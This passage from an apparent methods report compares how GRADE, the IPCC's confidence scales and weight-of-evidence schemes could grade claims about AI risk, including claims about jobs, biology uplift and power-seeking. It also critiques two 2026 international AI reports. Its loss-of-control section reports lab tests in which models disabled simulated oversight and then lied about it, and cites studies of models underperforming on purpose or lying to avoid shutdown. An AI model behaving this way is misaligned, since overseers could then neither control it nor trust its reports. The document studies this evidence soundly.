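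The omicron case suggests a partial solution. The WHO panel concluded from quick laboratory tests that the old trials no longer applied. Researchers could likewise give an old model and its replacement the same short set of practical tasks, and use the difference in results to judge how far the old trial still applies. They would first need to check that results on the short tasks predict success in a full trial.

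**Imprecision.** The statistics work the same way for AI, as long as the assessor counts independent observations, not repeated runs of the same tasks.

**Publication bias.** Researchers could count the missing antidepressant trials because a regulator had a record of them. AI companies don't have to register their tests, so nobody knows how many unpublished ones exist. A common check is to plot each study's result against its precision and look for a gap where small studies with unfavourable results should be. Guyatt and colleagues advise having at least ten studies for this, and AI research rarely has ten on the same question.

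The direction of the bias is also unclear. A company might hide a test that made its model look dangerous, or one that made it look less capable than its rivals. When small company tests make up most of the evidence, an assessor can at best record publication bias as strongly suspected and lower the certainty rating by one level, without claiming to know how much the missing results would change the answer.

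**Rating up.** Successive models could serve as increasing doses. If repeated trials found more uplift with each more capable model, that would support a causal claim. But as in the coffee example, the pattern could have another cause. Newer models often come with better tools and more practised users, and either could produce the same result.

### Extensions for other kinds of evidence

Researchers have extended GRADE to several fields where randomised trials are rare or impossible. Of these, environmental health is the closest to the jobs claim, because nobody can randomly expose people to pollution for decades. The group that maintains GRADE started a project on environmental health in 2014, according to *The Extent of the Use of GRADE in Campbell Systematic Reviews*. *Development of the WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* describes how WHO adapted GRADE to observational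 studies of noise. Researchers have also adapted GRADE to climate assessment.

These adaptations have not resolved the main complaint. *Occupational Benzene Exposure and Risk of Male Genital Cancers* objects that starting all observational studies at "low" may undervalue good ones where trials aren't feasible. Most grades in environmental health are still low or very low. If reviewers grade research on AI and employment by the same rules, a wide range of evidence could end up in the bottom two categories, and readers would then learn little from the grades about which studies to trust.

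GRADE's usual rules are about the effects of doing something, so claims about frequency need separate treatment. WHO and the International Labour Organization faced this problem when they estimated how many workers are exposed to particular hazards. *Assessing the quality of evidence in studies estimating prevalence of exposure* explains that its researchers developed a new method because no existing one suited such studies. A claim about how often agents disobey in ordinary use would need a similar method.

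In *GRADE Guidelines 30*, Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues extend GRADE to the results of models, meaning calculations that combine several inputs. *Certainty of the Global Burden of Disease 2019 Modelled Prevalence Estimates* applies their approach to back pain, neck pain and arthritis. It assesses both the credibility of the model, including its structure and calibration, and the certainty of its inputs. In *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, the reviewers start with the lowest certainty rating among the main inputs, then consider reasons to lower it further.

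Under this rule, a risk estimate that depends on a guess would start at very low certainty, however precise it looks. Suppose someone estimates deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks by multiplying the number of people who try, the chance that AI lets them succeed, and the deaths per success. The biology claim supports the second input at low certainty. If the number of people who try is a guess, the whole estimate starts at very low. An assessor could treat the argument for power-seeking in the same way, with its premises as inputs. It would also start at very low because nobody can yet observe the systems it describes.

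GRADE-CERQual covers findings from qualitative research, such as interviews and observation. Each finding starts at high confidence, and the assessor looks for problems with the methods of the studies, the fit between the data and the finding, the amount and richness of the data, and their relevance to the question. It could be used to grade explanations of why AI fails to help someone in a laboratory. In the pilot study with ten participants, for example, observers saw the model confuse people by inventing details about the equipment. This observation is highly relevant, but it comes from one small group in one laboratory, so the finding that invented details are a common obstacle would probably rate as low confidence.

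## Grading with the IPCC's scales of evidence and agreement

Climate scientists have no second Earth to use as a control. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses their research, therefore needed a way to grade physical theory, computer models and historical measurements together. Economists who study AI and jobs face a similar difficulty.

### From evidence to confidence

A team of scientists writes each chapter of an IPCC report. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask the team to start by rating the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust. The rating covers four things:

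- the type of evidence, such as theory, measurements, models or expert judgment;
- its amount;
- its quality;
- its consistency, meaning how far the results support one explanation instead of several.

Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. A thousand runs of one climate model would add to the amount of evidence, but they would all share the model's mistakes.

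The team then rates agreement as low, medium or high, based on opinion across the scientific community and not just within the team. Consistent results don't guarantee agreement, because several weak studies can share a flaw and reach the same wrong answer.

Finally, the team combines the two ratings into a confidence level: very low, low, medium, high or very high. The table shows what the guidance requires for each combination. "Ratings only" means the team reports the evidence and agreement but gives no confidence level.

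| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence level if possible | Confidence level if possible | Confidence level or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence level if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Ratings only | No explicit rule | Confidence level if possible |

Confidence rises towards the top right of the table, but no formula sets the level. Two teams could both choose "medium evidence, high agreement" and still follow the rules if one reported medium confidence and the other high. The guidance also doesn't specify how many studies make evidence robust, or how to weigh one excellent study against five mediocre ones. Its writers later explained that teams should give a confidence level whenever they can for the three combinations without an explicit rule.

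Confidence is a judgment about whether a finding is valid, so "high confidence" doesn't stand for 80% or any other probability. A team adds a likelihood term only if it can estimate a probability from statistics, models or expert judgment, and normally only if its confidence is already high or very high. The terms run from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1%) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100%). Some overlap, such as "likely" (66 to 100%), which includes all of "very likely" (90 to 100%). "About as likely as not" means a probability of 33 to 66%, and teams shouldn't use it to mean that they don't know.

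The team explains its ratings in a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence, the assumptions and how the team reconciled conflicting results. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that members write down their own ratings before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it. If the evidence is overwhelming, the team can state a finding as fact without using the scales, as the fourth report did when it called the warming of the climate "unequivocal". The team should present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and should explain why it is doing so.

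### How the scales changed

The IPCC first gave all its authors common guidance for the third report, published in 2001, but its three working groups used the terms differently in that report and in the fourth, published in 2007. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, in the fourth report the group on physical science mostly used likelihood, the group on impacts mixed likelihood with confidence, and the group on cutting emissions used only evidence and agreement. Confidence levels still had numbers attached then, so they were easy to mistake for probabilities.

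In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's work and recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to put subjective probabilities on vaguely defined outcomes. For the fifth report, the IPCC removed the numbers from the confidence scale and made evidence and agreement the basis of every key finding. The sixth report followed the same guidance. An assessor who uses a report from the seventh cycle, now under way, should check which guidance it followed.

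### Whether the American and Danish studies disagree

In July 2026 the United Nations panel compared two results that bear on the jobs claim. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel took the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

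The American figure comes from a paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Its headline estimate is now 19%, up from 13% and 16% in earlier versions. The Danish result comes from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) by Humlum and Vestergaard, who surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to government records of jobs and pay.

The panel's explanation doesn't fit what Humlum and Vestergaard found. Employment of young workers also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development and customer support. Danish employers can hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones. The near-zero result comes from a different comparison, between workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots and similar ones that did not.

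| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Country and latest data | United States, June 2026 | Denmark, December 2024 |
| Comparison | Young workers in more exposed and less exposed occupations | Adopters and non-adopters within 11 exposed occupations |
| Main result | Employment 19% below where it would be had it kept pace | No detectable effect on pay, hours or young workers' share of jobs |
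| Main weakness | Exposed occupations differ in other ways, such as education | Effects that reach adopters and non-adopters alike don't show up |

The Danish estimates rule out a change of more than 2% in total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. That alone would not contradict the American result. If young workers hold about 8% of the jobs and their employment falls by 19%, total employment falls by only 1.5%.

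The estimate for young workers is more informative because it rules out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in their share of jobs at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, compared with other workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encouraged them, so even the largest fall consistent with the data would have lowered young workers' overall share of jobs by about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). That share actually fell by about 0.6 points, so on this calculation employers' adoption of chatbots explains at most a quarter of the fall.

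That limit assumes that workers at non-adopting workplaces did not use chatbots, but about 40% of workers had used one at work even where employers did nothing to promote them. Active promotion roughly doubled that share. If the effect on young workers' jobs is proportional to the share of staff who use chatbots, comparing workplaces at 80% and 40% would capture only half the effect at the first group and none of the effect at the second. After correcting for this, the largest effect consistent with the data would explain almost four fifths of the fall, although the best estimate would still be close to zero.

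Employers may also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not they had adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as an alternative explanation to adoption. These freezes would count as an effect of AI under the jobs claim, because they would not have happened without the spread of generative AI. The American pattern is compatible with this explanation, since the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than more departures.

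The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Young workers lost ground in both countries, and the Danish study is good evidence against the explanation that employers cut junior jobs after adopting chatbots. The Danish data stop at the end of 2024, before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so the study is weaker evidence about the period when the American gap kept widening.

### Placing the jobs claim in the matrix

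Other studies help separate the size of the American decline from its cause. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* was first published in 2025 and now has data up to the first half of 2026. It reports that the number of workers under 30 fell by 9.3 log points in the most exposed quarter of occupations and rose by 3.0 in the least exposed quarter, a gap of about 12%. Among young workers without a bachelor's degree, the gap was about 17%. If the decline were simply a problem for graduates, it should have been smaller in this group.

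The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind that in the least exposed by 2.2 percentage points in the survey, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll records. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but their estimates have opposite signs for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may explain part of the difference.

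The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the early evidence on employment mixed. It cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. It also cites research on an online freelancing platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. The speed of the decline suggests that AI was the cause, but the result may not apply to regular employees, because a client can drop a freelancer far more easily than an employer can reorganise a department.

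The evidence on the cause is harder to reconcile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that young workers' employment fell by 17.9 points more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Controlling for education reduces this gap to 9.1 points, while controlling for exposure to interest rates barely changes it. They find that remote work makes little difference, but Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, find that it explains much of the pattern.

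Some of the decline is also a return to normal after the pandemic. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, so the fall exceeds the earlier gain by about 17 points. The fall was sharpest in states where people use AI most. This supports AI as a cause, but those states may differ in other ways.

An assessor can now grade the size, direction and cause of the decline separately. The ratings below are illustrative.

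| Finding about the United States | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers' employment has fallen in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones | Medium | High | High |
| The shortfall is about 19% across the whole economy | Medium | Low | Low |
| Generative AI caused a fall in their employment (the jobs claim) | Medium | Low | Low |

An IPCC team would write the last finding as "Generative AI has reduced employment of young Americans in exposed occupations (medium evidence, low agreement, low confidence)". The team could justify including a low-confidence finding because the topic is a major concern.

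The claim shouldn't get a likelihood term. The estimate of 17.9 points has a standard error of 3.6, which gives a 95% interval from about 11 to 25. It would be fair to call the relative decline at the firms in the payroll data "virtually certain", but the interval measures only random error in the comparison between occupations and doesn't show whether AI caused the difference.

Linking American payroll records to each employer's use of AI would raise confidence in the claim the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't do this with their current data, because ADP, the company that supplied the records, hides the identity of the firms.

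### How IPCC authors use the scales

Janzwood (2020) interviewed people who wrote the fifth report and found that they used the scales differently and wanted clearer guidance. Some treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others treated confidence as a separate judgment about how good a likelihood estimate was, which is closer to what the guidance intends.

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed scientists contributing to the sixth report. When the survey described a finding with low evidence and low agreement, only 12% declined to give a confidence level, although the guidance for such findings is to report only the evidence and agreement ratings. The survey may have encouraged people to give a confidence level by offering five levels and only one way to decline. Still, the result suggests that many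 IPCC authors either don't know the rule or don't follow it.

The scientists also let the stated level of confidence affect how they interpreted likelihood. Kause and colleagues asked them what range of probabilities "likely" conveyed. Half of the answers fell within the official range of 66 to 100% when the term came with "high confidence", but only 18% did when it came with "medium confidence", because the scientists moved their estimates towards 50%. American intelligence analysts avoid this problem by stating confidence and likelihood in separate sentences, while IPCC reports often put them in the same one.

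Differences between disciplines are less certain. In the survey, 81% of physical scientists said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. However, only 16 physical scientists answered, so the 81% represents 13 people. One respondent illustrated why the scales may suit some fields badly by asking, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" The jobs claim raises the same difficulty, since economists can accept all the data and still disagree about which comparison is valid.

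"Agreement" is also ambiguous. The guidance for the fourth report defined it as concurrence in the literature, which could mean that studies get similar results. The 2010 guidance's writers later described it as consensus across the scientific community. Kause and colleagues suggest that assessors could measure it either by comparing effect sizes across studies or by surveying experts. These methods can give different answers. Most studies of young workers find a relative decline in exposed occupations, so an assessor who looks only at results might rate agreement on the jobs claim as medium. The rating above is low because it reflects the dispute over what caused the decline.

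IPCC reports have used the term "high confidence" more often since the first report in 1990. Climate science has improved a great deal in that time, but the advice to leave out most low-confidence findings also tends to raise the share of high-confidence ones. A report on AI risk that followed this advice strictly would omit much of what governments want to know about, including most claims about future systems.

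### Comparing and combining the IPCC scheme with GRADE

The two schemes rank the four example claims in roughly the same order. The GRADE column gives the results from the previous section.

| Claim | GRADE | IPCC scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Starts at high | Robust evidence, high agreement; very high confidence or a statement of fact |
| Biology | Low | Limited evidence, medium agreement; low confidence |
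| Jobs | Low or very low | Medium evidence, low agreement; low confidence |
| Power-seeking | Very low | Limited evidence, low agreement; no confidence level |

GRADE makes the assessor's reasons more explicit than the IPCC's scales do, because its users record a reason for each possible weakness. A team using the IPCC's scales could rate the evidence on jobs as medium without asking whether researchers had left studies unpublished, because the scheme has no separate step for this. A good traceable account would cover such points, but how good the account is depends on the team.

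The IPCC scheme shows disputes between experts better than GRADE, which has no separate rating for disagreement over how to interpret the same results. Readers of the IPCC version of the jobs claim can see that there is a fair amount of evidence and that experts disagree about what it means. A "low" rating under GRADE could equally describe a question that hardly anyone has studied.

The IPCC counts theory and knowledge of mechanisms as evidence from the start, whereas GRADE sets its starting level by study design. An IPCC team could grade each premise of the power-seeking claim separately, because Mastrandrea and colleagues advise rating a conditional finding apart from the condition it depends on. The team might then assign medium confidence to the premise that extra resources help with most goals, but give no confidence level for the claim as a whole.

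When grading evidence from models, GRADE's extension starts from the weakest of the main inputs, while IPCC teams have more freedom. For the fourth report, scientists combined several kinds of climate model to project warming by the end of the century. No formal procedure could merge such different results, so they used expert judgment to set a range from 40% below to 60% above the average of the main models. They made the upper side wider because models that included the carbon cycle projected extra warming. The scientists could check their models against physics and past temperatures. GRADE's rule is safer for forecasts of AI takeover, which have no comparable checks, because the IPCC's freedom could let a team turn guesses into a confident-looking range.

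Researchers have also tried to join the two schemes. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds GRADE-like steps to the IPCC's method. In a combined scheme for the jobs claim, a team could use GRADE's reasons for rating down to decide where the evidence belongs between limited and robust:

- **Risk of bias:** serious, because of confounding.
- **Inconsistency:** serious for the size of the decline, since the payroll gap for 2022 to 2024 is six times the survey gap, but less so for its direction.
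- **Indirectness:** serious for the Danish study, which covers another country and ends 18 months before the date in the claim.
- **Imprecision:** minor in the payroll records but serious in the national survey.
- **Publication bias:** unknown.

A strict team could lower the evidence from medium to limited on these grounds. With low agreement, the jobs claim would then fall in the corner of the matrix where the guidance allows no confidence level. The team would also need to base its agreement rating only on what experts think, because it would already have counted the conflict between results under inconsistency.

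## How current AI reports judge evidence without a formal scale

Governments that want to know how strong the evidence on AI risk is will probably turn to two international assessments from 2026. Bengio and colleagues published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February, and a scientific panel set up by the United Nations published its *Preliminary Report* in July. Both describe the strength of the evidence mainly in ordinary prose, so readers have to work it out from the wording, the references and the lists of gaps.

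### Asterisks, gaps and reviewers

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every "industry-affiliated" reference, meaning that a for-profit AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. Asterisks mark 18 of the 81 references (22%) in the section on biological and chemical risks and 14 of 81 (17%) in the section on loss of control. These figures include references in boxes and captions, and count each reference once.

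Counting this way understates how much the biology section depends on companies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 counts once, but the writers cite it eight times. Many of the independent references are about defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the passages on how general-purpose AI could help someone develop a weapon, 7 of 17 references (41%) are industry-affiliated, compared with 4 of 25 (16%) in the passages on mitigations.

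The rule also misses some industry involvement. A paper with five company employees among its eleven authors gets no asterisk, and neither does a university study that a company paid for. Two documents from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, also have none. One reference lists Anthropic as the publisher but has no asterisk, which looks like a slip. Marking the two Forum documents and the Anthropic reference would raise the shares to only 25% and 19%.

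An asterisk marks a possible conflict of interest, but an assessor must decide whether it matters for the claim. Five references, all with asterisks, support the statement that developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. The asterisks don't weaken this claim, since companies are the best source on their own decisions. A possible conflict matters more when a company's own trial is the main evidence that its model helps people.

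The introduction calls the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities "robust". According to the executive summary, harms from AI-generated content are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The summary also describes AI's exact effect on the number of cyberattacks as unknown. A reader who sees only the introduction won't know that "robust" applies to the evidence that these problems exist, but not to the evidence of how often they occur.

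Each section on a risk also lists gaps in the evidence. The biology section notes that developers report their tests in varying detail or withhold the results, and that most tests cover one tool at a time, while an attacker might combine several. The writers conclude that the tests could be overestimating or underestimating the risk. GRADE users would recognise these problems as publication bias and indirectness, and would also have to decide how far each one lowers the rating.

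The report comes closest to grading evidence in a table on cyberattacks. For each type of threat, the table lists the trend from 2024 to 2025, quoted evidence and a judgement of whether AI contributed materially. In one case, the judgement is that AI appears to have contributed but was probably less important than other factors.

Outside specialists review the early drafts. A full draft then goes to nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior advisers, and to representatives of civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Companies can correct mistakes about their own models, though they also have an interest in how the writers describe them. The writers decide which comments to accept.

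### The United Nations panel

The 40 members of the United Nations panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write their report. They say it reflects the best available evidence, but they give no rule for choosing sources, don't mark which ones come from industry, and don't define a scale for evidence or confidence. In a box on AI's ability to find software flaws, they give examples from three widely used pieces of software, OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, without citing a source. The panel has yet to consult outside experts more widely, and the United Nations (2026) promises in a press release that the first comprehensive report will come in 2027.

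The members describe the report as a broad consensus and say that no member has to endorse every point. That statement covers the whole document, so a reader can't tell whether every member accepted a particular finding or a third of them doubted it.

The panel also lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs and the malicious use of biology. The list omits loss of control, although the evidence about it is at least as uncertain. The panel calls the seven areas examples, so the omission may mean nothing. But without ratings, a reader could easily conclude that the panel is more confident about loss of control than about biology.

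The United Nations report states some findings more strongly in its executive summary than in its body. According to the body, automated laboratories have collected data more than ten times as fast in materials research. According to the summary, they have increased "the speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold, but a laboratory can collect ten times as much data without making ten times as many discoveries. The body also cites an estimate that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary changes this to "over 60%" and 1945, and leaves out the country.

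In the press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, goes further and describes the findings on inequality as "independently verified". The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, which is different from verifying it.

The two reports are also less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second, two senior advisers to the first sit on the second's panel, and the panel cites the first report repeatedly. Agreement between them therefore adds little evidence unless it rests on different studies.

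### The implied grades on biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues write that controlled studies and benchmarks "suggest" AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, and that larger studies are needed to confirm this. They cite three sources, two of them industry-affiliated. One is Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. Another is a benchmark on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, but this benchmark does not measure how much AI helps novices.

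The writers call Anthropic's trial a "real-world uplift study", although the participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work. Under GRADE, the small number of participants would lower the rating by one level, and measuring plans instead of practical success could lower it by two more. That leaves moderate certainty that AI improves the plans and very low certainty that it helps people carry them out. The word "suggest" is therefore too strong for the second claim, though fair for the first.

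The report also mentions two earlier studies that found little or no effect, and notes that their samples were small. That criticism applies even more to Anthropic's trial, which had far fewer participants than OpenAI's 2024 study. An assessor who had to rate imprecision would probably have noticed this.

Five months later, the United Nations panel wrote that "studies show" AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy biological agents, but that the size of the risk is poorly understood. The panel cites no studies there. Hong and colleagues had published their laboratory trial in those five months, and it did not establish a benefit. The panel may have had other work in mind, such as Zhang's study of computer tasks, but readers can't tell. The biology claim received a low certainty rating under GRADE, which would justify writing that AI "may be" lowering the barrier.

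### The implied grades on loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They report that models in laboratory tests have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. They also say that the models had been told to reach their goal "at all costs", which helps readers judge the result. Their passage on this and related behaviour cites 19 sources, 5 of them (26%) industry-affiliated. They claim little more than that these things have happened in tests, and the evidence for that is strong.

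They write that there isn't enough evidence to determine whether today's behaviour would scale up to a loss of control. This corresponds to a GRADE rating of very low, the same as for the power-seeking claim.

They have weaker support for one of their more reassuring statements, that models showing such behaviour "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". They cite nothing for it, and researchers can only report the cases they noticed. They also warn in the same section that dangerous tendencies could go undetected until a model is in use.

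The writers handle disagreement fairly well by explaining that experts differ about the risk because they expect different things of AI's future abilities, behaviour and uses. This is more informative than an IPCC rating of "low agreement". But the references are a poor guide to how many experts are on each side. The writers cite six for the view that outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are implausible, but two of those four are studies of sceptical arguments, and their authors may not accept those arguments.

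The United Nations panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they gain autonomy, and that current oversight can't manage it adequately. The panel cites no sources in this passage and mentions no disagreement. It also doesn't say how hard control must be to regain before it counts as lost, so it may mean a more ordinary failure than Bengio and colleagues do. Elsewhere the panel cites studies in which models recognised that they were being tested or deliberately underperformed. Those studies are good evidence that oversight has gaps, but they don't measure how fast the risk is growing.

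Both reports cite the same 2024 survey of AI deception, but for different claims. Bengio and colleagues cite it for an example of a game-playing AI that explained its silence by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. The United Nations panel cites it as evidence of models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down", although the survey came out before the shutdown experiments of 2025 and 2026.

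The table compares the strength that the wording implies with the strength that the evidence seems to support. The ratings are illustrative.

| Claim | Sources cited with it | Implied strength | Supported strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps more than the internet with weapons development (Bengio and colleagues) | 3, of which 2 industry-affiliated | Low to moderate | Moderate for written plans, very low for practical work |
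| AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons (United Nations) | None | High | Low |
| Models have undermined oversight in laboratory tests (Bengio and colleagues) | 19, of which 5 industry-affiliated | High | High |
| The risk of losing control grows significantly with autonomy (United Nations) | None | High | Low or very low |

### Comparison with GRADE and the IPCC

| | GRADE | IPCC | Bengio and colleagues | United Nations |
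|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the writers state the question? | Yes, in a fixed format | They state each finding, in no fixed format | They define the topic and some key terms | They name the topic |
| Do they give reasons for the grade? | Yes, for every step | Yes, in the traceable account | Often, in the text and the lists of gaps | Sometimes |
| Can a reader trace it? | Yes | Usually | To the sources, but often not to the judgment | Not in the passages on biology and loss of control |
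| Do the same words mean the same in another chapter? | They have set definitions | They have set definitions, though authors apply them differently | Not reliably | Not reliably |

The last row matters most to someone comparing risks. A minister deciding whether to spend more on biosecurity or on controlling AI agents can read the sections on both risks in either report and still not know which has better evidence. Readers have the same problem comparing editions. Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence on loss of control has increased but is still insufficient, and they could truthfully write the same next year whether the evidence had doubled or hardly changed.

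### Whether informal judgment is good enough

Speed is a good reason to skip a formal scale. The panel wrote its report in three months, and grading every claim with GRADE would have taken much longer. Even without formal grading, reports fall behind the research. Bengio and colleagues considered only evidence published before December 2025, so they missed the laboratory trial and the 2026 incidents that Christiano described.

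The evidence is also so mixed that a scheme designed for another field can make it harder to judge. If GRADE put nearly all of it in the bottom two categories, readers would learn more from a good sentence about a study than from its grade. For example, it is more useful to know that researchers told a model to succeed "at all costs" than that somebody rated the study down for indirectness.

Another argument for prose, that grades suggest more precision than the evidence allows, is weak when the scale has only four broad levels. It would be a strong objection to giving a probability of catastrophe to the nearest percentage point. Most readers already treat "robust" and "studies show" as grades, and defining these terms would only make clear what the writers meant by them.

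Lack of time does not explain most of the faults in the two reports either. A writer who had to list the studies beside each claim would have seen that there were none to list for the "studies show" claim. Checking the summary's claim about materials discovery against the body of the report would have taken a few minutes.

A report written in a hurry could grade only its ten or twenty most important findings and leave the rest ungraded. Each graded finding would need one stated claim, a rating from a defined scale, the studies behind it and its main weakness. For the biology section of the *International AI Safety Report*, one entry might read: "Claude Opus 4 helped people write better plans for acquiring biological weapons (moderate certainty, from one small trial by the developer). It is very uncertain whether the model would help them carry out those plans, because nobody in the trial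 did laboratory work."

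## Combining different kinds of evidence

Most important claims about AI risk draw on more than one kind of evidence. An assessor may have an experiment on people, some model evaluations, a few incident reports and a theory, which can't simply be averaged. Scientists who assess chemicals have the same problem with studies of farmers, mice and cells. They use weight-of-evidence assessment, in which they combine the evidence to judge how strongly it supports each possible answer to a question.

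Many of their methods go back to the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill. In 1965 he listed nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal: its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, its timing, whether more exposure brings more disease, its plausibility, its fit with other knowledge, experimental evidence, and analogy. Hill didn't make any of them a strict requirement, though people often treat them as minimal conditions, according to *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017). Two of GRADE's reasons for rating evidence up, a large effect and a dose-response gradient, match viewpoints on Hill's list.

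For the jobs claim, the evidence on timing is mixed, but the sharper fall in states where people use AI most looks like a gradient. Hill's list has no rule for combining these two observations into one conclusion.

### EFSA's three steps

Hardy and colleagues wrote their guidance for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks. The guidance divides the work into three steps.

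Assessors assemble the evidence and group similar pieces into lines. Some lines can each answer the question alone, such as two experiments that both measure how much AI helps novices. Others answer it only in combination. For example, to estimate the number of AI-assisted attacks, an assessor needs to know both how many people will try and how often AI lets them succeed.

Assessors weigh each line of evidence by judging its reliability and relevance separately. Reliability is how likely the information is to be correct, and relevance is how much it would help answer the question if it were fully correct. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is fairly reliable but less relevant to newer models.

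To **integrate the evidence**, assessors check whether the lines of evidence are consistent and whether any depend on each other. If two lines conflict, assessors shouldn't simply dismiss one as unreliable, because the question may have two answers and need to be split. Their conclusion gives the range of possible answers, with probabilities if they can estimate them. If they can't narrow a probability to less than the full range of 0% to 100%, Hardy and colleagues tell them to consider whether the evidence supports any conclusion.

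The guidance suggests leaving out one line of evidence at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. It doesn't prescribe how to weigh the evidence, so assessors can use anything from discussion to a statistical model.

### IARC's fixed rules

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, gives its assessors less discretion. They grade three streams of evidence, and fixed rules determine the classification from the three grades. The table lists the main rules from the agency's 2019 procedures (IARC (2019)).

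| Studies of people | Studies of animals | Mechanism | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | Group 1: carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Group 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong only outside exposed people, limited or inadequate | Group 2A: probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
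| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in other experimental systems, limited or inadequate | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2B |
| Most other combinations | | | Group 3: not classifiable |

Evidence from people is "sufficient" if the experts can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but they can't rule them out. Animal evidence is usually sufficient if the substance causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. Mechanistic evidence is strong if several experimental systems consistently show that the substance has properties typical of known carcinogens, such as damaging DNA. Special rules cover animal tumours that arise in ways that don't occur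 in humans, and chemicals closely related to known carcinogens.

The groups describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk, and "probably" doesn't stand for any particular probability. A substance in Group 3 isn't necessarily safe. The experts can depart from the rules in exceptional cases if they explain why.

### Why the agencies disagreed about glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In 2015 IARC classified it as probably carcinogenic, and later that year EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, who took part in the European assessment, compare the two sets of judgments in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (2017).

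| Evidence | IARC | European assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of people | Limited | Too weak to count as limited |
| Studies of animals | Sufficient | Unlikely to be carcinogenic |
| Mechanism | Strong, for DNA damage and oxidative stress | Unlikely to damage DNA in people |

The rules for combining evidence explain little of the split over glyphosate. If IARC's experts had graded the three streams of evidence as the Europeans did, IARC's 2019 rules would have put glyphosate in Group 3. Conversely, *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate* (Portier, Armstrong and colleagues, 2016), which defends IARC's conclusion, points out that European rules allow a classification similar to "probably carcinogenic" when the human and animal evidence are both limited. IARC graded both at least that high.

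IARC and EFSA disagreed about whether glyphosate can cause cancer. European regulators also work out whether people's actual exposure is dangerous, which IARC does not, but this doesn't explain the disagreement because both conclusions were about the hazard. IARC also assessed glyphosate together with the products that contain it, while EFSA assessed glyphosate alone. Tarazona and colleagues think this mattered for the evidence on DNA damage, because some studies found effects from the products but not from pure glyphosate. A workshop described in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* concluded that neither difference was a main reason for the disagreement.

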